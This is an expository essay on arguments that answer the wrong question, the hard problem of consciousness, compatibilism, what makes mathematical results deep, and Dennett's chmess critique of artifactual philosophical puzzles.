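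Later logicians often used the name more narrowly. Isaac Watts, an English minister who wrote a popular logic textbook in the eighteenth century, called the fault "a mistake of the question". Someone commits it by proving a different point that may at first seem to settle the matter. For example, a person might prove that St Paul was a Roman by birth and conclude that he was not a native Jew, although he could have been both.

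Two things probably encouraged this narrower use. Most other ways of failing to refute a claim already had their own names, which left the general name for this one. People also began to apply the idea outside formal debates, where there may be a question to answer but nobody defending a fixed claim. Usage never became fully consistent. Lander University's *Ignoratio Elenchi* treats the term as a catch-all for irrelevant arguments, and quotes Douglas Walton's complaint that twentieth-century textbooks mixed several fallacies together under it.

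In ICAR's *Relevance*, the linguist Christian Plantin distinguishes the complaint that an argument's reasons don't support its conclusion from the complaint that its conclusion doesn't answer the question. Only the second complaint can apply to a correct argument.

### Counting the answers that remain

We can test whether a conclusion answers a question by listing the possible answers and checking which ones it rules out. The idea comes from linguistics. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, describes conversation as a kind of game in which people try to find out how things are. At any moment they have a "question under discussion", which they have accepted and are trying to answer. An assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers that question.

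One of Roberts's examples is "Who did Mary invite?" If the only people she could have invited are Alice and Grace, there are four possible answers: both, only Alice, only Grace, or neither.

| Conclusion | Answers it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mary invited Alice but not Grace | Both; only Grace; neither | Full answer |
| Mary did not invite Grace | Both; only Grace | Partial answer |
| Mary invited at least one of them | Neither | Partial answer |
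| Alice and Grace are sisters | None | Irrelevant |

(By Roberts's formal definition, a partial answer has to settle whether Mary invited some particular person, so the third conclusion would not count. But ruling out "neither" is clearly some progress, and Roberts's informal explanation allows it.)

The last conclusion becomes relevant if everyone knows that Mary never invites one sister without the other, since it then rules out "only Alice" and "only Grace". We therefore have to include what both sides already accept. Suppose this leaves *n* possible answers open, and we then add the argument's conclusion:

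- If one answer remains, the conclusion is a full answer.
- If more than one but fewer than *n* remain, it is a partial answer.
- If all *n* remain, it is irrelevant to the question.
- If none remain, either the list was incomplete or the question rested on a mistake.

An author cannot make a conclusion relevant by adding just any assumption. If we assume that Mary invites Grace every Tuesday, even the day of the week becomes relevant to whether she invites Grace. When only one side accepts the connecting assumption, the author has to argue for it. Aristotle similarly held that someone who proves a point about a "cloak" in a debate about a "doublet" must still show that the two words mean the same thing.

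The test needs two adjustments for philosophy. Some good arguments only make an answer less likely, so we should ask whether their conclusions change how probable any answer is. Many philosophical claims are either necessarily true or impossible, so the list should contain the answers that people in the dispute defend, even if some may turn out to be impossible.

### Explaining consciousness

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) complained that many explanations of consciousness explain something else. People use the word for several abilities, such as telling things apart, paying attention and reporting one's own thoughts. He called the problems of explaining these abilities "easy" because we know we need to find the mechanisms that produce them, though that might take a century or two. The "hard problem" is to explain why using these abilities comes with experience,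 such as the look of deep blue or the smell of mothballs.

In his view, a typical paper begins with the mystery of experience, presents a theory of some ability, and ends with the claim that consciousness is not so mysterious after all. He compared this to a "bait-and-switch", in which a shop advertises one thing and sells another.

One of his examples is a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch about brain activity that oscillates 35 to 75 times a second. These oscillations might bind together information about one object, such as a cup's colour and its shape. Suppose the theory is right about this. There are too many possible explanations of experience to list, but we can check the theory against three well-known positions:

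- Once we have explained what the brain does, there is nothing left to explain.
- Experience is a physical process, but explaining what the brain does is not enough to show this.
- Experience is a basic feature of the world, and special laws connect it with physical processes.

People who hold any of these views can accept that the oscillations bind information. The theory may fully explain how binding works, but it does not help us choose between the three views. Chalmers did not think Crick and Koch were really claiming otherwise, and quoted an interview in which Koch proposed leaving subjective feelings aside and studying something easier.

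Daniel Dennett defends the first position and denies that there is a separate hard problem. He imagines someone who insists that biologists have explained how organisms grow, reproduce and repair themselves, but not why they are alive. This person is confused, because being alive consists in doing such things. Dennett thinks that once we have explained everything the brain does, people who still ask for an explanation of experience are making the same mistake.

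Chalmers replied in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that the cases of life and consciousness are different. Even vitalists, who thought life required a non-physical force, wanted to know how matter could do what living things do, not why doing those things was accompanied by life. The comparison shows that a question of this form can be confused, but it doesn't show that the question about experience is confused.

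Dennett also says that when he examines his own mind, he finds only reactions and abilities that need explaining, whereas Chalmers says he finds the experiences themselves. Chalmers admits that he assumes this, but argues that Dennett has the burden of proof because most people share the assumption, and he mentions informal surveys. These surveys may show which view most people find natural, but they are weak evidence that it is true.

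If Dennett is right, a complete theory of the brain's abilities would leave nothing out. But a theory about oscillations does not show that he is right, so a reader who doubts him still needs an argument. Tom Clark proposes, in *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), that the hard problem is to discover which brain functions constitute experience. Evidence about oscillations could help answer that question by ruling out rival candidates, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that experience consists of brain functions.

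### Have compatibilists changed the subject?

In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, the American philosopher William James dismissed attempts to reconcile freedom with determinism as a "quagmire of evasion". He said that if freedom just means acting without external constraint, it presents no problem, since everyone agrees that we sometimes act that way and sometimes don't. For James, the real question was whether more than one future is possible. For example, if he walked home from a lecture along Divinity Avenue, could he have taken Oxford Street instead, with everything up to the moment of choice exactly the same?

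The biologist Jerry Coyne makes a similar charge in *Questions for compatibilists* (2013), on his website Why Evolution Is True. He says that "free" used to mean independent of one's bodily makeup and environment, and that philosophers redefined it to mean things like not having a gun to one's head.

Suppose a compatibilist proves that, even if determinism is true, people sometimes do what they want without anyone forcing them. Whether it is fair to say that this proof answers the wrong question depends on which question the compatibilist is trying to answer.

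| Question | Does the conclusion help to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Could a person have acted differently, given exactly the same past and laws of nature? | No |
| Does determinism mean that somebody is always forcing us to act? | Yes, it shows that the answer is no |
| Can people be morally responsible if determinism is true? | Only with a further premise about what responsibility requires |

James's complaint succeeds for the first question. But the third question has an equally good claim to be the traditional problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) notes that philosophers usually think moral responsibility requires free will, and sometimes define compatibilism as a view about responsibility. A compatibilist who addresses this question could add the premise that people are responsible for what they do when they understand their actions and nobody is forcing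 them. Opponents will reject that premise, so the compatibilist has to defend it, but doing so does not change the subject.

In a comment on *More on free will from Jerry Coyne* (2012), the philosopher Jean Kazez points out that the accusation seems to assume that freedom means being able to choose otherwise. Compatibilists can deny this. They then disagree with their critics about what freedom is, which is part of the debate.

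Critics sometimes compare compatibilism to proving that God exists by defining "God" as the sum of all material things. An atheist could accept that conclusion and still be an atheist. Quillette's *In Defense of Compatibilism* (2019) describes this objection and says it misses the point. One good reason to reject the comparison is that the new definition of God leaves out almost everything believers and atheists were arguing about. Compatibilists, by contrast, usually claim that their kind of freedom is enough for praise and blame, which are a large part of why people care about free will.

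James wanted to drop the word "freedom" because both sides claimed it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns this idea into a general method in which we ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1), and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom-2). The two may agree that determinism allows freedom-1 and excludes freedom-2. If they disagree about which one responsibility requires, they have a real dispute. But if they also agree about how much responsibility each kind would give us, and about everything else that matters, they are probably arguing only about a word.

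Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may really disagree about responsibility, while the compatibilist J. J. C. Smart and the incompatibilist Derk Pereboom may differ mainly over what the word "responsibility" means. So we can't give one answer for all compatibilists about whether they have changed the subject.

Some compatibilists do try to answer James's question. They say when we describe James as a person making a choice, he really could have taken either street, even if physics fixes the path of every particle in his body. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* objects that this view still "talks past" the traditional worry. James could ask whether those particles might have gone down Oxford Street given the same past, and the answer would be no.

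### When the question is at fault

Sometimes one person has the authority to decide what the question is. In an example from ICAR, a student asks a teacher for three more points because he will otherwise fail the exam. He may be right that he will fail, but the teacher is "master of the question", and the question is what grade the work deserves.

In philosophy, there is often no one who can settle which question is at issue. Each side can define the question its own way and dismiss the other's answer as irrelevant, and anyone accused of missing the point can reply that the critic is asking the wrong question. ICAR leaves this decision to third parties, such as a judge or an informed audience. For a published argument, this usually means the readers, who can at least hold authors to their own question.

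Readers should also check whether a charge of irrelevance depends on a disputed theory. According to Man Without Qualities' *Ignoratio Elenchi*, the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that concluding the state should promote a social ideal, such as equality, was always irrelevant in an argument about what the state should do. This followed from his view of what politics is, and people who reject that view have no reason to accept the charge.

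"You are asking the wrong question" can mean that the question rests on a mistake or that another question matters more. Suppose a father asks which of his two sons broke a window, and a neighbour proves that a hailstone did it. The proof is highly relevant because it rules out both of the answers he was considering. Suppose instead the neighbour says that the important question is who will pay for the glass. That may be good advice, but either son could still have broken the window.

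Dennett claims that the hard problem rests on a mistake, so he needs to show that nothing about experience is left to explain. Balaguer's charge in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate* is more like the neighbour's advice. He argues that whether compatibilism is true is almost irrelevant to what human decision-making is like. Even if he is right, that does not settle whether compatibilism is true.

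A remark can still be useful without answering the question under discussion. *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that Roberts's theory makes false predictions about remarks on the discussion itself. "We should talk about something else" is a sensible remark in many conversations, even though it doesn't answer the question.

### Why the switch is hard to see

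Aristotle thought that these arguments deceive us because the difference is so small that we treat a qualification such as "in this respect" as if it added nothing. Checking the argument line by line may not reveal the mistake, since every line can be correct. The mistake is that the conclusion doesn't answer the original question, which may be thirty pages earlier.

A switch between questions is even harder to notice when both use the same word. If the question in the introduction is why there is consciousness and the explanation on the last page is of "consciousness", the two seem to match, even if the explanation covers only abilities such as reporting mental states. Chalmers recommends calling such abilities "awareness" and keeping "consciousness" for experience. Readers can then see that the question was about consciousness and the explanation is about awareness.

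Researchers can also be drawn to the easier question without meaning to mislead anyone, because they already have methods for studying attention and memory, and their results can be impressive. A reader who has just followed a good explanation of attention may not notice that it was supposed to explain something else.

We can catch a switch in meaning by rewriting the opening question and the conclusion, replacing each important term with its meaning in the argument. If "free" means "not forced by anyone" throughout the argument, "Determinism is compatible with freedom" becomes "Even if determinism is true, people sometimes act without anyone forcing them." We can then ask whether the author's opponents ever denied this.

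### When an easier question helps

Answering a different question can still be progress. Chalmers thinks the easy problems are worth working on, and calls them some of the most interesting unsolved problems in cognitive science. He also thinks a theory of how the visual system tells colours apart might explain how our experiences of different colours are related, even if it could not explain why we have them.

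Answering an easier question can also help answer the original one. In Roberts's example, people want to know what kinds of seafood John will eat, so they ask whether he is allergic to clams. If he is, they know he won't eat clams, which is a partial answer. If he isn't, they have learned less, because he might refuse clams for another reason, such as keeping kosher.

Before answering an easier question, we can check whether it would help us answer the original one. For each possible answer to the easier question, we ask which answers to the original it would rule out or make more or less likely. If no answer to the easier question would do this, it is not a step towards the original one, though it may be interesting for other reasons.

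For example, suppose we want to know whether people can be responsible if determinism is true, and we first ask whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, given the same past and laws of nature. Determinism excludes that ability. If responsibility requires it, determinism excludes responsibility, and we have a full answer. If responsibility doesn't require it, determinism might still exclude something else that responsibility requires, such as being the ultimate origin of one's choices, but incompatibilists would have lost one of their main arguments.

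## What makes a mathematical result deep?

Mathematics is a good test case for significance because mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, and correct results still differ enormously in worth. A computer could quickly prove a million facts like 17 × 19 = 323, but no journal would publish them, while mathematicians call their best results "deep". Significance is harder to isolate in philosophy. Philosophers who disagree about an argument's worth often disagree about its premises too, so it is hard to tell which disagreement explains their verdicts.

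(Depth in this sense is not inferential depth, which only counts the nested suppositions in a deduction.)

### Hardy's two marks

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy thought that a serious theorem contains significant ideas, and that a significant idea must be at least general and deep. A general idea is part of many mathematical constructions and helps to prove theorems of many kinds. He thought mathematicians can recognise a significant idea, but only after years of working with such ideas. He doubted that his own analysis would be worth much.

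Hardy found depth even harder to define than generality. He said that deeper ideas are usually harder to grasp, but that depth is not the same as difficulty. For example, he considered many theorems about whole-number solutions to equations superficial, even though they are hard to prove. But he thought the ideas behind the ancient proof that the square root of 2 is irrational were quite deep, although no mathematician now finds them difficult.

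Hardy pictured mathematical ideas as lying in layers, with the idea of an irrational number (one that is not a fraction) below the idea of a whole number. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses only whole numbers, so Hardy considered that theorem less deep than the theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational. But a theorem can have several proofs, and these may use ideas from different layers.

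### Progressions that nobody can avoid

An arithmetic progression is a sequence of numbers with equal steps, such as 2, 7, 12, 17. You can choose five numbers from 1 to 9, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, without any three forming a progression, but you can't choose six. From 1 to 100 you can choose at most 27. The share falls from more than half to about a quarter, and it tends towards zero as the range grows.

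Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that the same is true of progressions of every length. For any length and any percentage above zero, if the range is long enough, every selection of that percentage of its numbers contains a progression of that length. For example, if the range is long enough, and it may have to be huge, any 0.1% of its numbers will include 23 that are equally spaced.

Szemerédi's theorem easily implies an older one. In 1927 Bartel van der Waerden showed that if you colour the numbers from 1 to N with a fixed number of colours, and N is large enough, some colour must contain an arithmetic progression of whatever length you like. With five colours, some colour covers at least a fifth of the numbers, so Szemerédi's theorem guarantees the progression. The argument uses the colouring only to show that one of the sets is large enough.

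Arana (2014), in *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem*, assumes that mathematicians consider this theorem deep and asks what makes it deep. He discusses four possible answers: who proved it, how they proved it, what it leads to, and what order it reveals. He also asks whether each answer would make depth precise, stable over time, and independent of human interests and limitations.

### Famous names and hard proofs

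Paul Raff and Doron Zeilberger pointed out that at least four winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had contributed significantly to work on Szemerédi's theorem. They took this as a sign of the theorem's depth. This is reasonable evidence, since people with a wide choice of problems probably avoid shallow ones.

Arana gives two reasons why depth can't be defined as whatever the best mathematicians prove. The best mathematicians also prove minor results, and this definition would count those as deep. And a reputation for talent may come from pedigree or glamour. If we had a better way to recognise a splendid achievement, we could apply it directly to the theorem and ignore who proved it.

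The number theorist Daniel Shanks thought of a deep theorem as one whose proof takes a great deal of work. The proof may be long, complicated or difficult, or it may use branches of mathematics that seem unrelated to the theorem. Szemerédi's proof is complicated enough that his paper includes a flow chart to guide readers through it. Paul Erdős, who had offered $1,000 for a proof, recalled colleagues saying that this was less than the minimum wage for the work involved.

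Arana objects that Shanks combines two unrelated qualities, being hard to prove and having a proof that borrows from a distant field. Hillel Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short and easy, but it uses ideas from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Szemerédi's original proof is extremely hard but stays within the theorem's own field. So if a theorem is deep in Shanks's sense, we still have to ask which quality makes it deep.

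A worse problem is that Szemerédi's theorem has at least four kinds of proof, which draw on different fields, and Shanks does not tell us which one determines its depth. All the known proofs are laborious, so we could make that the requirement for depth, but then the theorem would stop being deep if somebody found an easy proof, which would be strange.

### When a theorem loses its difficult methods

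Something like this happened to the prime number theorem, which says that the number of primes up to a large number N is roughly N divided by its natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 72,400 and the actual count is 78,498. The percentage error shrinks towards zero as N grows.

Hardy called the prime number theorem deep because its proof used "the most powerful methods of the modern theory of functions". These methods involve calculus with numbers that include the square root of −1, which seems far removed from counting primes. In the late 1940s Erdős and Atle Selberg found a proof that doesn't use them. Hardy had died by then, and Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, says we can only speculate about whether he would have changed his mind.

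A defender of Hardy's verdict could say that the theorem was never deep, and that mathematicians only thought so because they had not found the right proof. But then any theorem we now call deep might turn out to be shallow. The defender could instead say that the theorem was deep until the new proof appeared, which makes depth depend on what mathematicians know at the time.

The most attractive option is to say that the prime number theorem is still deep because its older proof reveals a connection between primes and the theory of functions. That connection still exists even though Erdős and Selberg proved the theorem without using it. Davis mentions an argument that the older proof is still more interesting in many ways.

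This option emphasizes what a proof connects rather than what it requires. Terence Tao similarly compared the many proofs of Szemerédi's theorem to the Rosetta Stone, which gives the same text in three scripts. Someone who understands one proof can translate part of that knowledge into another field. On this view, a new proof could make the theorem deeper, even if it was easier than the old ones. Arana thinks the idea is promising but unfinished, partly because nobody has a good account of when two proofs are really different.

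### Proofs that explain

Perhaps a proof is deep when it explains why its theorem is true. *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015), by the philosopher Marc Lange, argues that at least some proofs are deeper than others for this reason. A deep explanation may reveal a common structure behind two facts that seemed unrelated, showing that their similarity is no coincidence.

Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, discusses a simple example that Lange has also used. If you take the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal on a calculator keypad, in either direction, and then write them again in reverse, you get a number such as 123321 or 852258. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37.

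We could prove this by doing sixteen divisions, but it would still look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits always have equal steps, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

111,111*a* + 12,210*d* = 3 × 11 × 37 × (91*a* + 10*d*).

This shows where the 37 comes from. It also shows that the keypad is irrelevant, since 135531 is divisible by 37 even though the digits 1, 3 and 5 do not form a line on the keypad.

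The second proof is clearly more explanatory, but the theorem remains a curiosity. Lange's account seems right about some comparisons between proofs of the same theorem, and he did not mean it to rank theorems by importance. Lange (2016) also lists depth, explanatory power and fruitfulness as separate virtues of a proof, which suggests he does not think they always go together.

### A tiny saving with large consequences

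The way mathematicians award prizes probably fits best with the view that a deep theorem is fruitful, meaning that it leads to further important results. Ben Green and Terence Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. A result that Szemerédi proved as a step toward his theorem also became a central tool in the study of networks and in theoretical computer science.

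A discovery from 2026 shows how poorly the apparent size of a result can indicate its consequences. It concerns two well-known problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method that students learn takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The classic methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

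For decades nobody found a method with a lower exponent for either problem, and many researchers assumed that none existed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) proved them wrong in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the method, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. Claude also checked the paper's main results with the proof checker Lean.

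The new method for 3SUM saves very little work. Judging by the exponents alone, it does about 1% less work on a list of a million numbers. It would halve the work only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The method also has enormous fixed overhead that the exponents leave out, so it may be useless in practice as it stands.

The result matters because other computer scientists had used the two assumptions to explain why they had made no progress on dozens of problems. They had found many reductions, which are ways to turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. If a fast method for some problem would also give one for 3SUM, and 3SUM has none, then that problem has none either.

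Refuting the assumptions affected these problems in different ways:

- **Some problems now have faster methods.** One example is finding the cheapest way to edit one tree-shaped structure into another, which biologists use to compare RNA molecules. It is equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths, so a faster method for one gives a faster method for the other.
- **Other problems only lost the evidence that they were hard.** One example is deciding whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line. A fast method for this would give one for 3SUM, but nobody knows how to do the reverse. It is now an open question whether a fast method exists.

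Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe their central technique as simple, and say they had tried similar approaches before without success. Shanks, who looked for laborious proofs when judging depth, might therefore consider their result less deep than someone who looks at its consequences would.

The case also supports Arana's main objection to judging depth by consequences, which is that their value depends on our interests. If nobody had linked other problems to these two, lowering an exponent by 0.0008 would have been a curiosity, even with the same proof. Grønlund and Pettie's earlier paper, *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles*, refuted only the strictest version of the assumption about 3SUM, which was that *n*² steps are the best possible. Their saving was too small to lower the exponent, so it did not refute the weaker version that most later work relied on.

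A result can also lose importance as mathematicians' interests change. Results about ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas filled many nineteenth-century textbooks, but mattered much less once they became part of a more general theory. Something similar could happen to the 2026 result. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests new assumptions with lower exponents, such as 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for shortest paths. If these hold up, researchers could recover weaker versions of many of the old conclusions, though Gasarch jokes that this would last only until an AI system beats the new exponents too.

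The joke has a serious basis. In early October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their technique did not threaten another famous assumption, the strong exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula can be true. OpenAI refuted it too later that month, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts.

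Defining a deep theorem as one with deep consequences is circular unless we can identify some deep results in another way, so the definition does not by itself let us avoid relying on our interests. Counting all consequences equally would not help either, because every theorem has endless trivial ones.

### Order where nobody put any

On Arana's last account, a deep theorem reveals order in something that seemed to have none. The mathematician Gilles Godefroy described Szemerédi's theorem as finding "lumps of order in a formless dough". If you choose enough numbers, they will contain a long progression, even if you choose them haphazardly or try to avoid patterns.

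This account captures what is striking about the theorem, but what counts as striking depends on us. If a theorem is deep because it surprises people, a cleverer species might find nothing deep in it. A defender of the account therefore needs a measure of order that does not depend on surprise. A theorem would then be deep if its conclusion describes much more order than its premises do. Arana does not know how to construct such a measure.

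Logical content can't be what makes a result deep, because the conclusion of a valid argument never has more of it than the premises. For example, "this set contains a long arithmetic progression" seems to describe more order than "this set includes 1% of a sufficiently long range of integers", but it follows from that statement and so has no more content.

Even a good measure of order would miss some deep theorems. A famous theorem in number theory, which Andrew Wiles did most to establish, says that every elliptic curve of a certain kind comes from a modular form, which is a function with a great deal of symmetry. The premise seems to describe at least as much order as the conclusion. Another deep theorem goes in the other direction and attaches elliptic curves to modular forms. Order cannot increase greatly both from curves to forms and from forms to curves, so at least one of these theorems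 would not count as deep by that measure.

Surely these two theorems are impressive because they connect subjects that had seemed separate. The account based on order may describe only one kind of deep theorem.

### Gödel's theorem and what came after it

Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that depth belongs to the history of research on a theorem, not to the theorem alone. In its modern form, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, those axioms cannot settle every question about whole numbers. His second theorem shows that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

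Cheng proposes three criteria for depth:

- **Influence:** the theorem affects different scientific fields.
- **Fruitfulness:** it has important consequences and several difficult proofs, and leads to many new important theorems.
- **Unity:** it connects fields that seemed to have little to do with each other.

Gödel's theorem does well on these criteria. Gödel proved it by giving every formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about arithmetic. This connected the study of proof with the study of whole numbers. The statement he showed to be unprovable was artificial, in effect saying of itself that it has no proof. Mathematicians later found statements in ordinary number theory and combinatorics that the standard axioms of arithmetic also cannot settle. Gödel's theorem led people to look for these results, though they do not follow from it.

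Cheng says that the criteria are necessary for depth but not sufficient. In support of necessity, Cheng reports knowing of no deep theorem that fails all three, but this suggests only that a deep theorem must meet at least one. The definition of "important" is also circular, because it requires a result to have "profound consequences". We met the same problem when judging theorems by their consequences.

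More usefully, Cheng distinguishes a result's depth from its difficulty at a given time. Gödel's proof was hard for his contemporaries and is now standard material for first-year graduate students in logic, but few people would conclude that the theorem has become shallow. On the other hand, Cheng suggests that the irrationality of the square root of 2, which the ancients thought deep, may now seem too simple to be called that. Hardy disagreed about that theorem, so even good judges do not agree on whether a result can lose its depth.

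The historian Jeremy Gray traces the use of the word "deep" in mathematics to Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on number theory in the early nineteenth century. Gauss's successors agreed about which parts of that work were deep, and their reasons suggest that they saw depth as part of the structure of mathematics. French mathematicians, who thought more in terms of particular problems, used the word less readily. The successors' agreement and their reasons for it are some evidence that depth is more than personal taste, but they also shared a tradition, which could explain part of their agreement.

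### Could mathematics have gone another way?

If mathematics had to develop as it did, the importance of a result might be fixed in advance, even if people were slow to notice it. The French philosophers Gilles-Gaston Granger and Alain Michel disagreed about this, using the same example.

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. For example, 36 is both 4 × 9 and 6 × 6, but both products break down further into 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. This fails for some other kinds of number. If we allow numbers that include the square root of −5, then

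6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5),

and none of these four factors breaks down any further.

In the 1840s Ernst Kummer, working with a different kind of number, repaired such failures by introducing "ideal" factors, which do not exist among the original numbers but behave as if they did. In our example we need three, P, Q and R. The number 2 becomes P × P, 3 becomes Q × R, and the other two factors become P × Q and P × R. Both products then break down into P × P × Q × R, so 6 has only one complete breakdown.

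*History of mathematics and profound mathematical results* (Crocco, 2024) compares how the two philosophers understood such discoveries. Granger thought profound results combine surprise with foundation in varying proportions. Some mainly reveal unexpected facts, such as the links between prime numbers and certain infinite sums. Others reorganise a subject by uncovering a structure that nobody had noticed. Kummer's work did both, because a surprising failure led to new objects that became part of the basis of modern algebra. Granger also believed mathematical problems make certain new concepts necessary, so people who solve the same problem in different ways find the same structure and differ only in style.

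Michel (2024), in *Mathematics and 'Depth'*, responds by tracing how Richard Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker each generalised Kummer's idea. Dedekind treated an ideal factor as the infinite set of all the numbers it divides. Kronecker distrusted infinite sets and gave rules for calculating with the factors instead. Most mathematicians followed Dedekind, and Kronecker's approach came to look like the product of a narrow philosophy. Leading mathematicians recognised only decades later that he had been working towards a theory that would unite number theory with algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations.

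This is good evidence against the idea that mathematics could have taken only one path. Its implications for depth are less clear. Perhaps Kronecker's work was deep all along and his readers missed it, or perhaps it became deep when others found uses for it. Michel seems to favour the first view, since he treats the decades people took to understand the work as a sign that it was profound. Either way, an expert who judged it in 1900 could easily have been wrong about how important it would turn out to be.

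### What could change the verdict?

The most widely shared idea in these accounts is that deep results connect things that seemed unrelated. Hardy's generality, Tao's Rosetta Stone, Lange's common structures and Cheng's unity all include some version of it. Most of the accounts also agree that a difficult proof is not enough. They differ more in how stable they make depth:

| Where the account finds depth | What could change its verdict |
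|---|---|
| The people who proved the theorem | A change in their reputations |
| The difficulty of the proof | An easier proof |
| The explanation that the proof gives | A different choice of axioms |
| The consequences | New consequences, or new interests |
| The order that the theorem reveals | Perhaps nothing, but nobody has defined the measure |
| The history of research on the theorem | More research |

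Wilhelm argues that whether one proof explains more than another may depend on the starting points we choose.

None of these accounts yet makes depth both precise and permanent. Cheng accepts this, and says that judgements of depth are subjective over the whole open-ended course of research but can be objective about a fixed period. This seems right if we say exactly what we are judging. For example, the 2026 result on 3SUM refuted an assumption that many computer scientists relied on at the time, and this will remain true even if someone finds a far better method next year. Anyone can check it by reading the earlier papers. It is much harder to check whether the problems in those papers deserved so much attention.

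Judging a new result is harder still, because most of its consequences lie in the future. Someone who called Szemerédi's theorem deep in 1975 could point to the proof and the order the theorem revealed, but could not have known that it would help prove a theorem about primes three decades later.

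## What makes a philosophical question worth answering?

The old assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths mattered because dozens of other results depended on them. Dozens of papers can also depend on a philosophical puzzle, but sometimes only people working on that puzzle need those papers. An outsider may then wonder whether the puzzle was worth taking up.

### Chess with one rule changed

In *Higher Order Truths about Chmess*, Dennett (2007) warned graduate students about such puzzles by inventing a game called chmess. In chess, White has exactly twenty possible first moves, sixteen with pawns and four with knights, which anyone can prove from the rules without watching a game. Chmess is the same as chess except that the king moves two squares in any direction instead of one. It has as many truths as chess, and they are just as hard to discover.

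For example, the number of first moves White has in chmess depends on whether the king can jump over other pieces, which Dennett doesn't say. If it can't, White still has twenty, because White's own pieces block the king. If it can, White has twenty-three, because the king can jump to three empty squares. This result is as certain as the one about chess, but hardly anyone has a reason to want it.

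If people did take up chmess, some would publish faulty proofs and others would correct them. Dennett imagines one paper showing that Jones's proof overlooks a possibility, and another that this criticism relies on a lemma somebody has since challenged. Finding these higher-order truths of chmess could take real brilliance, which is why he quotes the psychologist Donald Hebb: "If it isn't worth doing, it isn't worth doing well." In the abstract of the journal version, *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), he calls many projects in contemporary philosophy "artifactual puzzles of no abiding significance".

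Dennett suggests two ways to check whether a philosophical question is worth answering. One is to see whether anyone outside academic philosophy can be made to care about the answer. The other is to teach the puzzle to bright undergraduates who are new to it. If they don't see the point, the experts may have persuaded one another that the puzzle matters. But he calls failing these tests only a warning sign. Some very difficult topics are worth studying even though they don't interest outsiders, and the best bold ideas usually meet disbelief or ridicule at first.

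### Why the players are poor judges

People can fall into this trap without being stupid or dishonest. In Dennett's story, a bright student who is unsure of their talent for philosophy writes a paper on a fashionable topic and gets an A. The student then learns the rules of that topic alongside friends who are also good at it, and they encourage one another. When someone doubts the assumptions behind the topic, the others set the doubt aside "for the sake of argument". By the time the student has published on the topic, it is hard to leave.

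When an eminent professor overstates a claim, it is an easy target, so a dozen newcomers may publish objections, reply to each other, and soon become experts on the replies. Dennett concludes that students shouldn't rely on their professors or fellow students to tell them whether a topic is worthwhile, since both have an interest in keeping it going. He mentions the promising philosophers who gathered around J. L. Austin to study ordinary language. He says that almost everyone rightly ignored their work within a few years of its publication.

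But we could tell much the same story about a good field. A student who started studying DNA in the 1950s might also have had an encouraging professor, clever friends and a career to protect. Insiders' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that a topic matters, but it doesn't count against the topic.

In a later interview discussed in The Conversation's *Indulge me this*, Dennett said the pressure to publish drives young philosophers to "toy topics" on which they can quickly write something clever. Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist before he became a philosopher, extends the complaint to science in The Philosophers' Magazine's *On the Uselessness of (Much) Academic Philosophy*. He recalls sitting through countless biology seminars and thinking, "clever, but who cares?"

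Peter Boghossian and James Lindsay develop the analogy in a chapter of a 2017 collection edited by Blackford and Broderick. They argue that chmess-like projects in philosophy touch on something real but then move away from it. This would make them harder to spot than chmess, because the first page may describe a problem that everyone cares about.

In his 2011 article "Philosophy Inside Out", Philip Kitcher argued that philosophers should turn from the supposedly timeless questions at the core of their subject to questions that matter to people's lives. Eklund (2013), in *Trends and Progress in Philosophy*, defends orthodox analytic philosophy against this criticism, and also defends its trends. Trends have some value, since fifty people studying an argument are more likely to find its mistakes than one person is, but this helps only if the argument is worth checking.

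### Chess is useless too

Understanding is valuable even when it has no use, but this is not an objection to Dennett, because he isn't asking for usefulness. The truths of chess have no use outside chess, and he is happy for people to study them because chess is "a deep and important human artifact". The relevant difference between chess and chmess is that people play chess.

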